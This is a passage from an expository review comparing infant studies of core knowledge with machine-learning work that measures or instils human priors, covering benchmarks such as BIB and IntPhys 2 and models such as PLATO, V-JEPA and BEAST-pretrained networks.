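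But pooling published studies can't fully correct for unpublished ones, and looking at a helper may not mean the same thing as choosing one. The preference was also fragile. When one of a puppet's five acts was out of character, babies showed no preference if that act came first, and the evidence for a preference was mixed if it came last. If babies do prefer helpers, the preference is probably much weaker than the result of 26 out of 28 suggested, and it is too uncertain to build into a machine as an established human prior.

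*What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reviews the consortium's first ten years. Babies' preference for the sing-song speech that adults use with them held up across 67 laboratories, although some laboratories found the opposite. Three later projects, including the one on helpers, gave null results or the reverse of what the researchers predicted. Larger samples also didn't settle what longer looks mean. McMillan and colleagues note that they could reflect surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that the tasks rarely distinguish between these.

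### Giving machines the same test

A test that needs no language or instructions can also be used on machines. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned studies of how infants understand agents into short animations that can be shown to babies or given to computers as input. In the animations, simple shapes move around a grid seen from above. They resemble a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which viewers see a large triangle chasing a small triangle and a circle. Eight familiarisation clips come before each test clip.

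| Expectation | What the shape does at first | Unexpected ending |
|---|---|---|
| Agents want objects, not places | Goes to one of two objects, always in about the same place | After the objects swap places, it goes to the old place and the other object |
| Preferences belong to particular agents | Keeps choosing one object | It chooses the other object (a new shape may choose either) |
| Obstacles limit what agents can do | Keeps choosing one object | It chooses the other although its favourite is within reach |
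| Some actions are only a means | Uses a key to remove a barrier, then goes to an object | It fetches the key when nothing blocks the object |
| Agents take efficient paths | Goes around a barrier to reach an object | It makes the same detour after the barrier has gone |

Test clips come in pairs with different endings, and a program passes if it rates the unexpected ending as less plausible. The unexpected ending usually looks more like the earlier clips, so a program that only matches images will tend to choose wrongly. The programs first learn from other scenes and must combine what they learned to handle the test. The neural networks that Gandhi and colleagues tried did not show infant-like reasoning.

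Gala Stojnić and colleagues then showed the animations to 11-month-olds and in 2023 published a comparison with neural networks. The babies expected the shapes to pursue objects instead of places, and to move efficiently, but the networks failed to match them. In Kunin and colleagues' collection, which includes these experiments, the babies showed much weaker effects on the other three tasks. The benchmark's answers for those tasks are based on earlier studies, some with older babies, that used people, hands and toys. A program that gets all five tasks right therefore does better than babies have clearly been shown to do on the same animations.

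*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) describes a program that reached near-perfect accuracy on most of the benchmark's tasks. Its model starts with priors about what agents want and how efficiently they act, then uses the familiarisation clips to infer the preferences and efficiency of the shape in the clips. This is good evidence that assumptions like those on the core knowledge list are enough to pass the test, but the researchers supplied those assumptions. In 2024 Matteo Bortoletto, Lei Shi and Andreas Bulling reported that a neural network called IRENE, which had to learn more for itself, outperformed earlier networks on three of the five tasks.

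A related test suggests that newer models recognize simple goals more easily than attempts to trick or coax. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, showed nine leading models animations of two triangles. When the triangles drifted at random or one pursued a simple goal, the models described the animations much as typical adults do. But when one triangle seemed to trick or coax the other, the models attributed much less intention to them than typical adults do. Unlike BIB, this test requires a description in words, so the models may have missed what was happening or just described it too plainly.

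### How secure the core knowledge list is

There is good evidence that babies can roughly compare numbers, but weaker evidence that they can do arithmetic. A 2017 meta-analysis by Joan Christodoulou, Andrew Lac and David Moore pooled 26 samples, totalling 550 babies, from studies like Wynn's. Babies looked longer at wrong answers, with an effect size of 0.34, though there was probably some bias towards publishing positive results. The pooled result doesn't answer Cohen and Marks's objection, because any flaw in the experiment's design carries over when it is repeated.

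Even if babies expect two dolls, they may be keeping track of two objects without using number. In 2002 Lisa Feigenson, Susan Carey and Marc Hauser let babies of 10 and 12 months crawl to one of two buckets after watching crackers go into each. The babies chose two crackers over one and three over two, but chose at random between two and four. A sense of number should make two against four easier than two against three. A system that can follow only three objects would instead fail when one bucket held four crackers.

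Most of the evidence about space comes from older children and animals. In 1994 Linda Hermer and Spelke hid a toy in a corner of a small rectangular room, turned toddlers around until they had lost their bearings, and let them search. The toddlers searched the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite about equally, since the two look the same in a rectangle. They did this even when a blue wall distinguished the two corners. In larger rooms, though, toddlers use a coloured wall. So the shape of a room matters to them, but they seem to find their way by shape alone only in some conditions.

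Of babies' expectations about agents, the best supported are that agents pursue goals and act efficiently. The evidence on efficiency doesn't depend on Woodward's design, and it comes from studies with people, puppets and geometric shapes. Babies also seem to apply this expectation selectively, because they don't form it about an agent that has moved inefficiently from the start. An engineer has less reason to rely on claims that babies understand tools, blocked goals or which preference belongs to which agent.

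The assumptions about objects are the best supported, with evidence from looking times, babies' play and newly hatched animals. But babies apply them less generally than the list suggests. Susan Hespos and Baillargeon found in 2001 that babies of four and a half months looked longer when a tall object disappeared completely behind a short screen. Babies didn't look longer when it disappeared completely inside a short container until they were about seven and a half months old. A machine given the general rule that an object can't fit in a space shorter than itself would apply it to both screens and containers, so it would have more knowledge built in than a five-month-old has.

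Babies may also expect something without being able to act on it. In 2000 Neil Berthier and colleagues rolled a ball behind a screen with four doors. The top of a wall stuck up above the screen, showing where the ball must stop. Most children under three opened the wrong door, although babies of two and a half months had looked longer when a ball seemed to pass through a wall. Looking longer only requires noticing that something is wrong after the screen lifts, while choosing a door requires predicting where the ball is. A machine that has to act must also predict this, so the infant studies don't show that the priors on the list would be enough for it.

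## Putting measured priors into machines

Engineers can find out whether a prior is enough by building it into a machine and testing what it can do. Some design the machine's structure around an assumption about the world. Others leave the structure alone and shape the machine's training, or fit the machine directly to people's answers. Some researchers take their priors from a psychological theory instead of from measurements.

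### Building the assumption into the structure

A *physics engine* is the software in a video game that works out how things fall and collide. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people predict physical events by running rough simulations of the same kind. They turned an ordinary physics engine into a model of human judgement by adding uncertainty. To judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, their program does four things:

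1. It takes a three-dimensional description of the tower and shifts each block by a small random amount, because a viewer can't see exactly where the blocks are.
2. It adds a small random push, because something might nudge the tower.
3. It runs the physics forward and records what share of the blocks fall.
4. It repeats this with new random shifts and pushes, and averages the results.

Thirteen people rated how likely each of 60 towers was to fall. Their average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the program's answers, but at only 0.64 with an exact simulation without random shifts or pushes. One tower was delicately balanced but would have stood. The program gave it almost no chance of standing, and people rated it among the least stable.

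The program had two adjustable numbers in this task, the size of the shifts and the size of the pushes, so a good fit to one experiment is only weak evidence for it. But Battaglia and colleagues kept the same numbers when they asked other people which way the towers would fall, and the program came within 45° of the average answer for 89% of the towers. In a harder task, people imagined someone bumping a table and guessed whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off. With stronger pushes to represent the bump, the program's correlation with people was 0.89. It dropped to 0.68 when the program ignored obstacles fixed to the table.

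People may still not be simulating physical events. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* points out that rules could work as well, if they describe physical behaviour common to many situations. In 2020 Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found that people often rated two physical events together as more likely than one of them alone. Simulation shouldn't consistently produce this mistake, because every run in which both events happen is also a run in which each one happens.

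Battaglia's program used physics written by hand. Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022) built much less into PLATO, the neural network they describe in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*. PLATO learned its physics from videos, but they built into its structure the assumption that a scene consists of separate objects that last over time and affect one another. They took this assumption from research on infants.

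PLATO turns each object in a video frame into a list of 16 numbers. It predicts each object's numbers in the next frame from the object's own history and its interactions with the others. Piloto and colleagues trained it on up to 300,000 computer-generated videos of things rolling, colliding and dropping into containers. They gave it a violation-of-expectation test, using the network's prediction error in place of a baby's looking time. They made the impossible videos by splicing possible ones together, so that both kinds contained the same frames and the same pairs of neighbouring frames. A network therefore couldn't pass by noticing one odd picture or one sudden jump.

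The table shows how often the impossible videos produced more prediction error than the possible ones. Guessing would give 50%. The comparison network represented the whole scene as a single list of 128 numbers.

| Assumption | What goes wrong in the impossible video | PLATO | Network without objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | A ball passes behind two pillars but never appears between them | 89% | 71% |
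| Inertia | A moving object changes direction without a cause | 73% | 69% |
| Solidity | An object passes through another | 72% | 50% |
| Persistence | A hidden object ceases to exist | 68% | 51% |
| Unchangeableness | A hidden object turns into a different one | 66% | 49% |

The comparison network scored 69% on inertia, but its score varied so much between training runs that this isn't reliably better than guessing. PLATO also did well, without further training, on another group's videos with new shapes, including versions of Baillargeon's drawbridge experiment.

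The assumption about objects seems to have helped most when the test videos differed from the training videos. In informal earlier work, Piloto and colleagues found a much smaller gap between the two kinds of network when the videos were similar. We would expect this of a useful prior, since it matters less when the training data already cover the case being tested.

However, the researchers supplied an outline of every object in every frame and matched the outlines from one frame to the next, so PLATO did not have to find the objects itself. Some of its advantage may come from this information rather than its structure. The outlines aren't the whole explanation, since PLATO failed the test before training, and another group's network failed a similar test despite having outlines. But a baby has to find the objects for herself, so PLATO shows only that physics can be learned from video once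 something else has found them.

PLATO learned from surprisingly little video, and did about as well with 50,000 videos as with all 300,000. It is unclear how much visual experience the smaller set represents. Piloto and colleagues equate it to 28 hours, but they equate the full set to about 52 days, which would make the smaller set nearly nine days.

### Training on data from a cognitive model

This approach is harder to apply to human choices between gambles, because there is no single known assumption to build in. Most people would rather have nothing for certain than a coin toss to win or lose $100, although the two are worth the same on average. Psychologists have documented many such departures from simple calculation, and no short theory explains them all. BEAST, one of the more accurate theories, combines an estimate of each gamble's average payoff with four tendencies, such as assuming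 the worst outcome and treating all outcomes as equally likely.

Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, gave a neural network a theory of human choice, BEAST, without building it into the network's structure. They generated about 100,000 pairs of gambles and used BEAST to predict what share of people would choose each gamble. They trained a network to reproduce these predictions, then trained it a little more on real human choices. This second stage changed the network's connections only slightly, so what the network had learned from BEAST acted as a prior.

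They tested this on a 2015 competition to predict human choices, which provided only 60 problems for training and 30 for testing. In the table, the typical error is the square root of the average squared error. With an error of 10, a method might predict that 60% of people would choose the gamble when 50% did.

| Method | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Network trained only on the human choices | 27.2 |
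| BEAST alone | 9.9 |
| Winner of the competition | 9.4 |
| Best earlier mixture of BEAST and machine learning | 8.4 |
| Network trained on BEAST's predictions, then on human choices | 7.3 |

Bourgin and colleagues worried that 30 test problems were too few to give reliable results, so they collected 242,879 choices on 13,006 new problems. With 1% of the training data, about 100 problems, the typical error was 12.6 points for a network that started from the cognitive model BEAST and 19.7 for one that didn't. With all the data, both had an error of 9.7. Starting from BEAST therefore reduced the need to collect thousands of human answers, but added almost nothing once the researchers had them.

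More human data can also introduce errors. In 2024, Tobias Thomas and colleagues found that participants in the large dataset chose too randomly, even when one gamble was clearly better. The researchers attributed this to noise in the online experiment. A network that learned those choices perfectly would predict more careless decisions than people probably make when the choice matters to them.

R. Thomas McCoy and Griffiths used a similar method for language. They began with a Bayesian model by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi, whose prior favours languages that have short descriptions in terms of a few basic operations, such as joining and repeating. The model can learn from a handful of examples, but it is too slow to use on real sentences. McCoy and Griffiths wanted a neural network with the same prior, so they transferred it by *meta-learning*, which means training a network to be good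 at learning:

1. Draw an artificial language at random from the prior. One language might contain AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on.
2. Let the network learn from a few of that language's strings, then test it on others.
3. Adjust the network's starting state so that it would have learned this language better.
4. Repeat with thousands of other languages.

The resulting network learned new artificial languages from about as few examples as the Bayesian model, while an ordinary network needed far more. It took minutes at most, whereas the Bayesian model sometimes took days. McCoy and Griffiths also trained their network on millions of words of English spoken to children. It did slightly better than an ordinary network and handled some nested sentences better.

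The improvement is much larger on artificial languages than on English, as expected, because the artificial languages came from the prior or were of the kind it describes. Nobody had measured this prior in people. It is a theory of what a language learner might assume, and the small gain on English is only weak evidence that children assume it.

### Fitting an explicit prior to people's judgements

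Researchers who have measurements can fit a prior to them directly. Ellis (2023) did this in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, using a game in which people learn that 16 belongs to a hidden set of numbers from 1 to 100, then rate how likely other numbers are to belong to it.

Suppose a chooser picks the example, 16, at random from the hidden set. The likelihood of 16 is 1/7 if the set is the seven powers of two up to 100, and 1/50 if it is the fifty even numbers. This one example therefore multiplies the odds of powers of two over even numbers by about seven. After four examples, 16, 8, 2 and 64, the factor is (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600. The likelihood of 16 would be even higher, 1/2, if the set contained only 16 and 97, but people don't consider that set because they give it a tiny prior.

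Ellis's program asks a language model to propose up to 100 descriptions of the set in English, such as "square numbers" or "numbers ending in 6". The same model then translates each description into a short computer program, which lists the numbers that fit. The likelihood of an example *x* under a description *C* is

$$P(x \mid C) = (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{[x \in C]}{|C|} + \frac{\epsilon}{100}$$

where [*x* ∈ *C*] is 1 if *x* fits the description and 0 if not, |*C*| is how many numbers fit, and ε is a small allowance for error. The prior is a score for the wording of the description:

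$$\log P(C) = \theta \cdot \phi(C) + \text{constant}$$

Here φ(*C*) is a list of 384 numbers that an existing network produces to represent the description's meaning, and θ is a list of 384 weights, which Ellis chose so that the program's predictions matched people's average ratings as closely as possible. This method avoids the problems with introspective reports because people only rated numbers and never had to say what rule they had in mind.

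With this fitted prior, the program closely predicted ratings that Ellis had left out of the fitting, though these came from just eight people. His other test used the answers of 1,596 people learning 112 rules about coloured shapes, such as "the largest blue one". The program's predictions explained 81% of the variation in their answers, and its accuracy was within three percentage points of theirs. Fitting the prior was essential here, because the probabilities a language model assigned to descriptions depended too much on their wording.

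Ellis then tried two rules that were not in the data. In the first, the correct shapes were those with the most common colour, and in the second, those with the least common. The program predicted that people would learn the first rule after two batches of examples and the second after four. Sixteen new participants learned the second rule after three batches, and also learned the first quickly. An older kind of Bayesian program could not learn either rule, because its designers had given it 28 basic concepts and, like Cyc's staff with the electric razor, had not anticipated that it would need another, for how common a colour is.

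The fitted weights are only part of the program's prior, because a description that the language model never proposes has a probability of zero regardless of the weights. Ellis fitted the weights together with other numbers, including the allowance for error and how fast people forget earlier examples. If any of these is wrong, the weights may be distorted to compensate, as a fitted speed prior can be by a mistake about noise. The weights also describe an average person, whereas the PriorProbe study measured each person's prior separately.

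### Learning from the tasks people meet in life

If people's priors come largely from experience, a machine might acquire them by having the same experience. Griffiths and Tenenbaum could look up how long people live, but there are no records of how often one quantity rises in a straight line with another. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to supply this kind of information.

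Jagadish and colleagues told Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, to name quantities that one could predict from others, such as a person's weight from their calorie intake, and to make up 20 pairs of numbers for each. This produced about 10,000 small prediction tasks. About 75% of the relationships were straight lines, 12% were exponential, 7% were quadratic and 6% went up and down in cycles. The straight lines mostly rose and passed close to zero. The researchers then used meta-learning to train a network on these tasks. The network never saw people's answers during training, so any resemblance to people had to come from the tasks.

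The network did resemble people in several ways. It learned rising lines more easily than falling ones, and straight lines more easily than curves. In most of the chains of students described earlier, people's answers also drifted towards rising lines. In one experiment, people looked at scattered points and drew the line they thought lay behind them. The network's squared error in predicting these drawings was 0.017 within the range of the points and 0.022 beyond it. A similar network trained on a prior that researchers had written by hand had errors of 0.026 and 0.042.

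Jagadish and colleagues applied the same procedure to sorting things into categories and choosing between two options, and tested it on 15 experiments. In one comparison of categorisation theories, their network best fit an estimated 43% of people, but a much older Bayesian model best fit 41%. For choices between two options, the network best fit 73% of people in one experiment and 63% in another. Language models that predicted people's answers directly did worse.

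The method's weak point is that the invented tasks may not resemble real life. The prompt introduced the user as a psychologist who wanted to run a function-learning experiment, so Claude may have produced the tidy examples that psychologists tend to use. Its training text presumably also included descriptions of the experiments that the network was later used to explain. Jagadish and colleagues compared the tasks with 60 real datasets and found similar patterns, but researchers also choose what to put in datasets, and they may prefer relationships simple enough to analyse.

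Even with perfect tasks, the result would show that experience is enough to produce these biases, not that people acquired them through experience. How people acquired them hardly matters to an engineer but is the main question for a psychologist, and varying the tasks would help to answer it. If a network trained mostly on falling lines came to prefer falling lines, then people who grew up with unusual relationships between quantities should have unusual preferences too.

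### Matching judgements of similarity

A learner's sense of which things are similar is also an inductive bias. Someone who thinks that wolves are like dogs will expect a new fact about dogs to hold for wolves, even with no evidence about wolves. Psychologists measure this sense of similarity with the *odd-one-out* task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one that belongs least.

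A network represents each picture as a list of numbers, from which a researcher can calculate the similarity *s* of any two pictures. A common way to turn this into a prediction is

$$P(k \text{ is the odd one out}) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s_{ik}} + e^{s_{jk}}}$$

where *i* and *j* are the other two pictures. Suppose the pictures show a brown dog, a white cow and a brown sofa. A network that pays too much attention to colour might give the dog and the sofa a similarity of 2 and the other pairs a similarity of 1. It then picks the cow 58% of the time. If nearly everyone picks the sofa, training the network to predict their choices will move the dog closer to the cow and further from the sofa.

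The largest study of this kind is a 2025 paper in Nature by Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues. They started with several million odd-one-out choices about pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. These were too few to retrain a large network without damaging what it had already learned, so the researchers kept an existing network fixed and trained only a small adjustment to its output. They used the adjusted network to make odd-one-out choices about a much larger collection of pictures, then trained other networks on those choices.

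The retrained networks agreed better with people, including in a new experiment where some pictures differed in broad type (an animal and a vehicle) and others only in detail (two breeds of dog). They also became better at learning new categories from a few examples and at recognising objects in unusual pictures. The right answers in those tasks don't depend on anyone's opinion of similarity, so the human judgements had given the networks useful information about the world.

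However, most of the training choices came from a network used in place of people, and any mistakes it made would have spread to the networks trained on those choices. Similarity also depends on the purpose. Someone deciding what to carry out of a burning house might group the dog and the sofa separately, but someone cleaning up brown hair would group them together. A single set of similarities can't represent both groupings.

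### Cognitive dark matter

All of these projects need data about how people think, but most had only data from small or narrow experiments. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) proposes collecting such data on a large scale. The paper uses its title term for brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, borrowing the name from the matter that astronomers can't see and infer from its gravity. Elsewhere, it defines the term as abilities that are rare in AI training data. These definitions are not quite the same, since the ability to adapt to a new rule, for instance, may seldom show in text but is easy to observe when someone plays an unfamiliar game.

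Mineault and colleagues list six kinds of dark matter: monitoring one's own thinking, switching strategy, learning throughout life, inventing new explanations, social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence. They think AI systems do brilliantly at some tasks and fail at others that look easier because data on these abilities is missing. In one of their tests, three leading models from late 2025 had to write a web page with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. The models drew the board and made the pieces movable, but often set up positions that were impossible or had no solution. A novice programmer would at least have checked the puzzles, though Mineault and colleagues concede that newer models may also check them.

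They propose three kinds of training data, each meant to get closer to the thinking behind an answer:

- *Hidden quantities in cognitive models.* Researchers fit a model to many people's behaviour and train the machine on what the model infers about their thinking, such as which moves a player considered. This extends the method that Bourgin and colleagues used, and works only if the cognitive model is roughly right.
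- *Process tracing.* This includes eye movements, mouse movements and think-aloud protocols, recorded while people work. It adds evidence that the finished answer doesn't contain. But people who think aloud seldom mention an assumption that always holds, so these records will probably contain more about strategies than about priors.
- *Paired records of brain activity and behaviour.* These come closest to measuring thought directly and cost the most. Earlier studies have found that training on brain recordings can make a network better at some tasks involving meaning or social understanding, and harder to fool with altered pictures.

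To show that the data are missing, Mineault and colleagues surveyed the 37 tests that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reported when they released their leading models in late 2025. They sorted mental functions into those AI has mastered, those where it has made partial progress and those AI researchers have rarely explored. Nearly all the tests covered functions in the middle group. The clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2 (another successor to Chollet's puzzles) and a customer service test. Mineault and colleagues also examined 21 large collections of brain recordings, most of them about vision and language, where AI already does well. Neuroscientists study the neglected functions too, but mostly in small, short experiments.

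The survey is useful as a list of what nobody has collected, but it explains AI's failures less well because its argument is partly circular. If a function counts as dark matter when AI researchers have rarely explored it, they will naturally have few tests for it. An AI model, GPT-5.2, also labelled which functions each test measured, although the researchers repeated this 50 times to see whether the labels were stable. Some of the gaps may also close without brain recordings. Mineault and colleagues say that models struggle in new situations with unknown rules, but a month after their paper's date, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which has completed all 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3.

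They also argue from how success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a system completes half of the tasks that take a person an hour. If it were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work, it would complete 80% of the tasks that take about 19 minutes. For models since GPT-4, the figure is about 12 minutes, and for people it is about two and a half. People's success therefore falls more gradually with length, which Mineault and colleagues attribute partly to people noticing and fixing their mistakes. But the human figure pools many people. If some are experts who can finish almost anything and others give up early, their combined success will fall gradually even if nobody fixes mistakes.

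Nobody has yet trained a large model on the proposed combined data, so the main claim is untested. The researchers suggest collecting about 500 hours of recordings before deciding whether to spend more. They also admit that ordinary AI research may solve the problem first, though the recordings would still be useful to psychologists. A good test would be to train two copies of a model, one on people's finished answers and the other on the same answers plus a record of how people reached them. If the second copy did no better on new tasks, the extra expense would be hard to justify.

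### When the prior is wrong

The harm a wrong prior does depends mainly on whether evidence can correct it. Suppose a machine starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a true hypothesis, and each observation is twice as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. After ten observations the odds slightly favour the hypothesis, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But if the machine gives the hypothesis a prior probability of zero, no amount of evidence can raise it.

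| How the prior gets in | What psychologists must supply | What can correct a wrong prior |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the machine | An assumption that holds nearly everywhere | Usually only a redesign |
| Data from a cognitive model | A model that gives a numerical prediction for any case | Enough real human data |
| Fitting to judgements | Many judgements, and the right likelihood | New judgements, if the true hypothesis is among those considered |
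| Invented everyday tasks | Experiments to check the result | More realistic tasks |
| Similarity judgements | Millions of simple choices | Choices made for other purposes or by other people |

Assumptions built into a model's structure are the hardest to correct. PLATO represents a scene as at most eight objects, which suits rolling balls but gives it no natural way to represent coffee divided between two cups, the sort of case that made liquids so difficult for Hayes. Infant research is a good source of structural priors because its best-supported findings are so general, but it doesn't establish where those findings stop being true.

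A wrong prior in a network's training is easier to correct, but only where there are data. Bourgin and colleagues' network could unlearn BEAST's mistakes about gambles like those in the experiments. It would presumably keep them for choices nobody had tested, such as gambles for a year's salary, and its users would have no warning. The same problem arises when a prior measured in one group of people is used with another. Rhythm priors from American listeners would poorly predict what sounds natural to the Tsimane'.

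A prior can also describe people accurately and still be wrong for the task. When Ellis tuned his program to give correct answers instead of matching people's, it became slightly more accurate than people but worse at predicting their answers. A robot that helps someone stack blocks needs both accurate physics, to predict that a delicately balanced tower will stand, and people's intuitive physics, to predict that the person will expect it to fall and reach out to steady it.

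## What machines learn from data without being given human priors

If the robot could learn both kinds of physics from data, engineers wouldn't have to supply either. Today's models learn from vast amounts of text, video and human behaviour, so they may absorb what people assume without anyone having to work it out.

To judge that claim, we need to ask whether a model has the knowledge, whether that knowledge takes the form it has in humans, and whether anyone can tell. A robot might be able to predict that the balanced tower will stand, but not that people expect it to fall. It might also be able to predict both and still fail a test because it can't see the blocks clearly.

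### What people leave out of text

*Reporting bias* is people's tendency to write down what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme demonstrated it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) by counting phrases in about a trillion words of web text.

| Written more often | Count | Written less often | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "murdered" | 2,843,529 | "breathed" | 725,034 |
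| "was late" | 368,922 | "was on time" | 23,997 |
| Eyes, as in "her eyes" | 18,455,030 | Spleen, as in "her spleen" | 47,216 |
| Plane crashes | 603,933 | Motorcycle crashes | 269,158 |

A program that treated these counts as real-world frequencies would infer that people murder about four times as often as they breathe. It would also infer that planes crash more often than motorcycles, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006. Lenat said that Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people it had data on from that time were famous.

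Gordon and Van Durme suspected that writers never state some basic knowledge, such as that solid objects keep their shape, that nothing can be in two places at once, and that people do things for reasons. These examples are close to the core knowledge list, so text may be worst at conveying the priors that psychologists consider most basic.

But text can convey an assumption without stating it. Someone who writes "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. People tend to mention an expectation when it fails, like the player who explained the teleport pipe only while giving up on it. A language model learns by predicting the next word, and it will predict "but" more accurately if it has learned what usually happens to dropped glasses. Current language models correctly answer that people breathe more often than they murder. Text still overreports unusual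 events, though, and this bias could distort a model's estimates of how common things are.

Captions are a harder case because their writers expect readers to see the picture. Someone posting a photo from a stadium mentions the game, not the number of people standing behind the field. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimated that only about 0.1% of two billion web captions describe where one thing is in relation to another. They then used OpenCLIP, a family of models that match pictures with captions, to test whether larger models and more data make up for the missing information.

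| Skill | Guessing | Small OpenCLIP model | Large OpenCLIP model | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position ("left of", "under") | 25% | 30.6% | 28.4% | 97.6% |
| Before or after an event | 50% | 58.5% | 52.0% | 97.0% |
| What something is not | 25% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 64.7% |
| Counting | 11.1% | 43.4% | 59.0% | 88.2% |

The OpenCLIP models did worse than guessing on negation because they tend to ignore the word "not". Given a picture of a red car, such a model scores "a car that is not red" higher than "a car that is not blue", because the first caption mentions the colour in the picture. Across 32 versions of OpenCLIP, trained on between 80 million and two billion pictures, more computing power improved performance on counting, barely improved it on negation, and didn't improve it on position or time.

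Kamath and colleagues conclude that scale alone can't overcome reporting bias. Their evidence supports this for models like OpenCLIP, which learn from whatever captions people wrote. The evidence is weaker for models like o1, which did much better. OpenAI doesn't disclose what o1 learned from, so outsiders can't tell whether scale helped or whether the company collected data to fill the gaps. The study also includes no models newer than 2024.

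People mention more of what they usually leave out when asked to. When people captioned 100 photographs with ordinary instructions, only 2 captions mentioned something absent and 2 mentioned what came before or after. When people were asked to include these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. But asking for counts and positions produced few or no extra captions about time. Someone therefore has to notice that an assumption is missing before they can ask for it, which was also the problem with Cyc.

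### Learning physics from video

Video records facts that people leave unsaid because everyone knows them. A video of a kitchen may show cups resting on tables instead of sinking through them, so a model that learns to predict video might learn how cups behave.

V-JEPA, a model from Meta, learns from videos by predicting parts that researchers have hidden. One network turns a video into lists of numbers that summarise what is happening in each part. Another predicts the numbers for the hidden parts. V-JEPA doesn't have to predict every pixel, so it can ignore details that don't matter, such as exactly how the leaves on a tree are moving.

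Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA with a version of the violation-of-expectation method. The model sees the start of a video and predicts the summary of what comes next. Its error *E* is the distance between that prediction and the summary of what actually follows. The researchers use pairs of videos that are alike except that one breaks a physical law, and calculate

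$$S = E_{\text{impossible}} - E_{\text{possible}}$$

The model passes if *S* is above zero, meaning that its measured surprise was higher for the impossible video. Guessing would pass 50% of the pairs. V-JEPA passed 98% in the IntPhys test, 66% in a second test and 62% in a third. Untrained copies did much worse on IntPhys, as did a model that predicts pixels and two models that learn mostly from text. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored over 70% on every property in IntPhys, although its training repeated those videos until it had processed the equivalent of 30 years of footage.

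Garrido and colleagues conclude that a machine can learn intuitive physics without hard-wired core knowledge. V-JEPA still has an inductive bias, as the No Free Lunch theorem requires, because its designers had it predict summaries instead of pixels. But unlike PLATO, it was given no object outlines and had no list of objects built into its structure.

V-JEPA learned something different from what babies know. It was good at detecting that an object had vanished, but performed close to chance when two objects collided or one passed through another, which even very young babies seem to notice. The researchers suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a learner may need to handle objects to understand how they interact.

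*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick in the way. The ball can roll straight on only if there is no brick, and can turn suddenly only if there is one, so a model can't pass by learning that one kind of movement looks odd.

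| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2, its successor | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos, another model that predicts video | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that accepts video | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | not reported | 96.4% |

The model scores on IntPhys 2 are the best of several runs, and the human score is a majority vote among three people, so both somewhat overstate typical performance. The gap between them is still very large. What V-JEPA learned about physics evidently doesn't carry over to realistic scenes, but the test doesn't show why. V-JEPA processes only a few seconds of video at a time, so it may have learned that a hidden ball continues to exist but still lose track of it when the camera turns away for too long.

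*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on video closer to what children see would help. A V-JEPA model trained on 472 hours of video from cameras that three young children wore on their heads scored 50% on IntPhys 2, the same as guessing. In the same comparison, a V-JEPA 2 model trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video scored 52%.

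The researchers conclude from this that neither the amount nor the kind of video is the main problem. But when every model is close to chance, the test can't show which training helped more. The 472 hours of children's video are also only a small part of what a child sees, equal to about six weeks for a child who is awake 12 hours a day. Children also push, drop and throw things, whereas the models were trained only on video.

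### Whether the surprise is in the right place

A model can pass a violation-of-expectation test for the wrong reason. The test usually averages the model's error over the whole picture and many frames, so a difference in the background could decide the result. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation became visible and calculated *S* only for those places and moments.

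This can change a model's score considerably. On videos from PLATO's test in which objects break the rule of continuity, the model trained on the three children's videos scored about 80% by the usual method but only 54% when the researchers counted only surprise at the violation. Much of its higher score therefore came from surprise at other parts of the picture. The same change in scoring raised a larger V-JEPA model's score slightly, from about 68% to 73%.

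Xu and Cai also examined a small model partway through its training on videos from babies' head cameras. The two scoring methods disagreed about 43 of 150 pairs of videos (28.7%). The model was right about only 66 pairs by one method and 71 by the other, slightly worse than guessing, and two methods of scoring a model this inaccurate will often disagree by chance. By the end of training, the methods agreed on about 89% of pairs.

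In one example, three models made larger prediction errors on the possible event than on the impossible one. Xu and Cai suggest, without having tested it, that this is because an object was moving in the possible video and missing from the impossible one. A moving ball is harder to predict exactly than an empty patch of floor. If so, a model could have learned that balls don't vanish and still make a smaller error when one does. Prediction error, like a baby's looking time, can depend on more than whether an expectation was violated.

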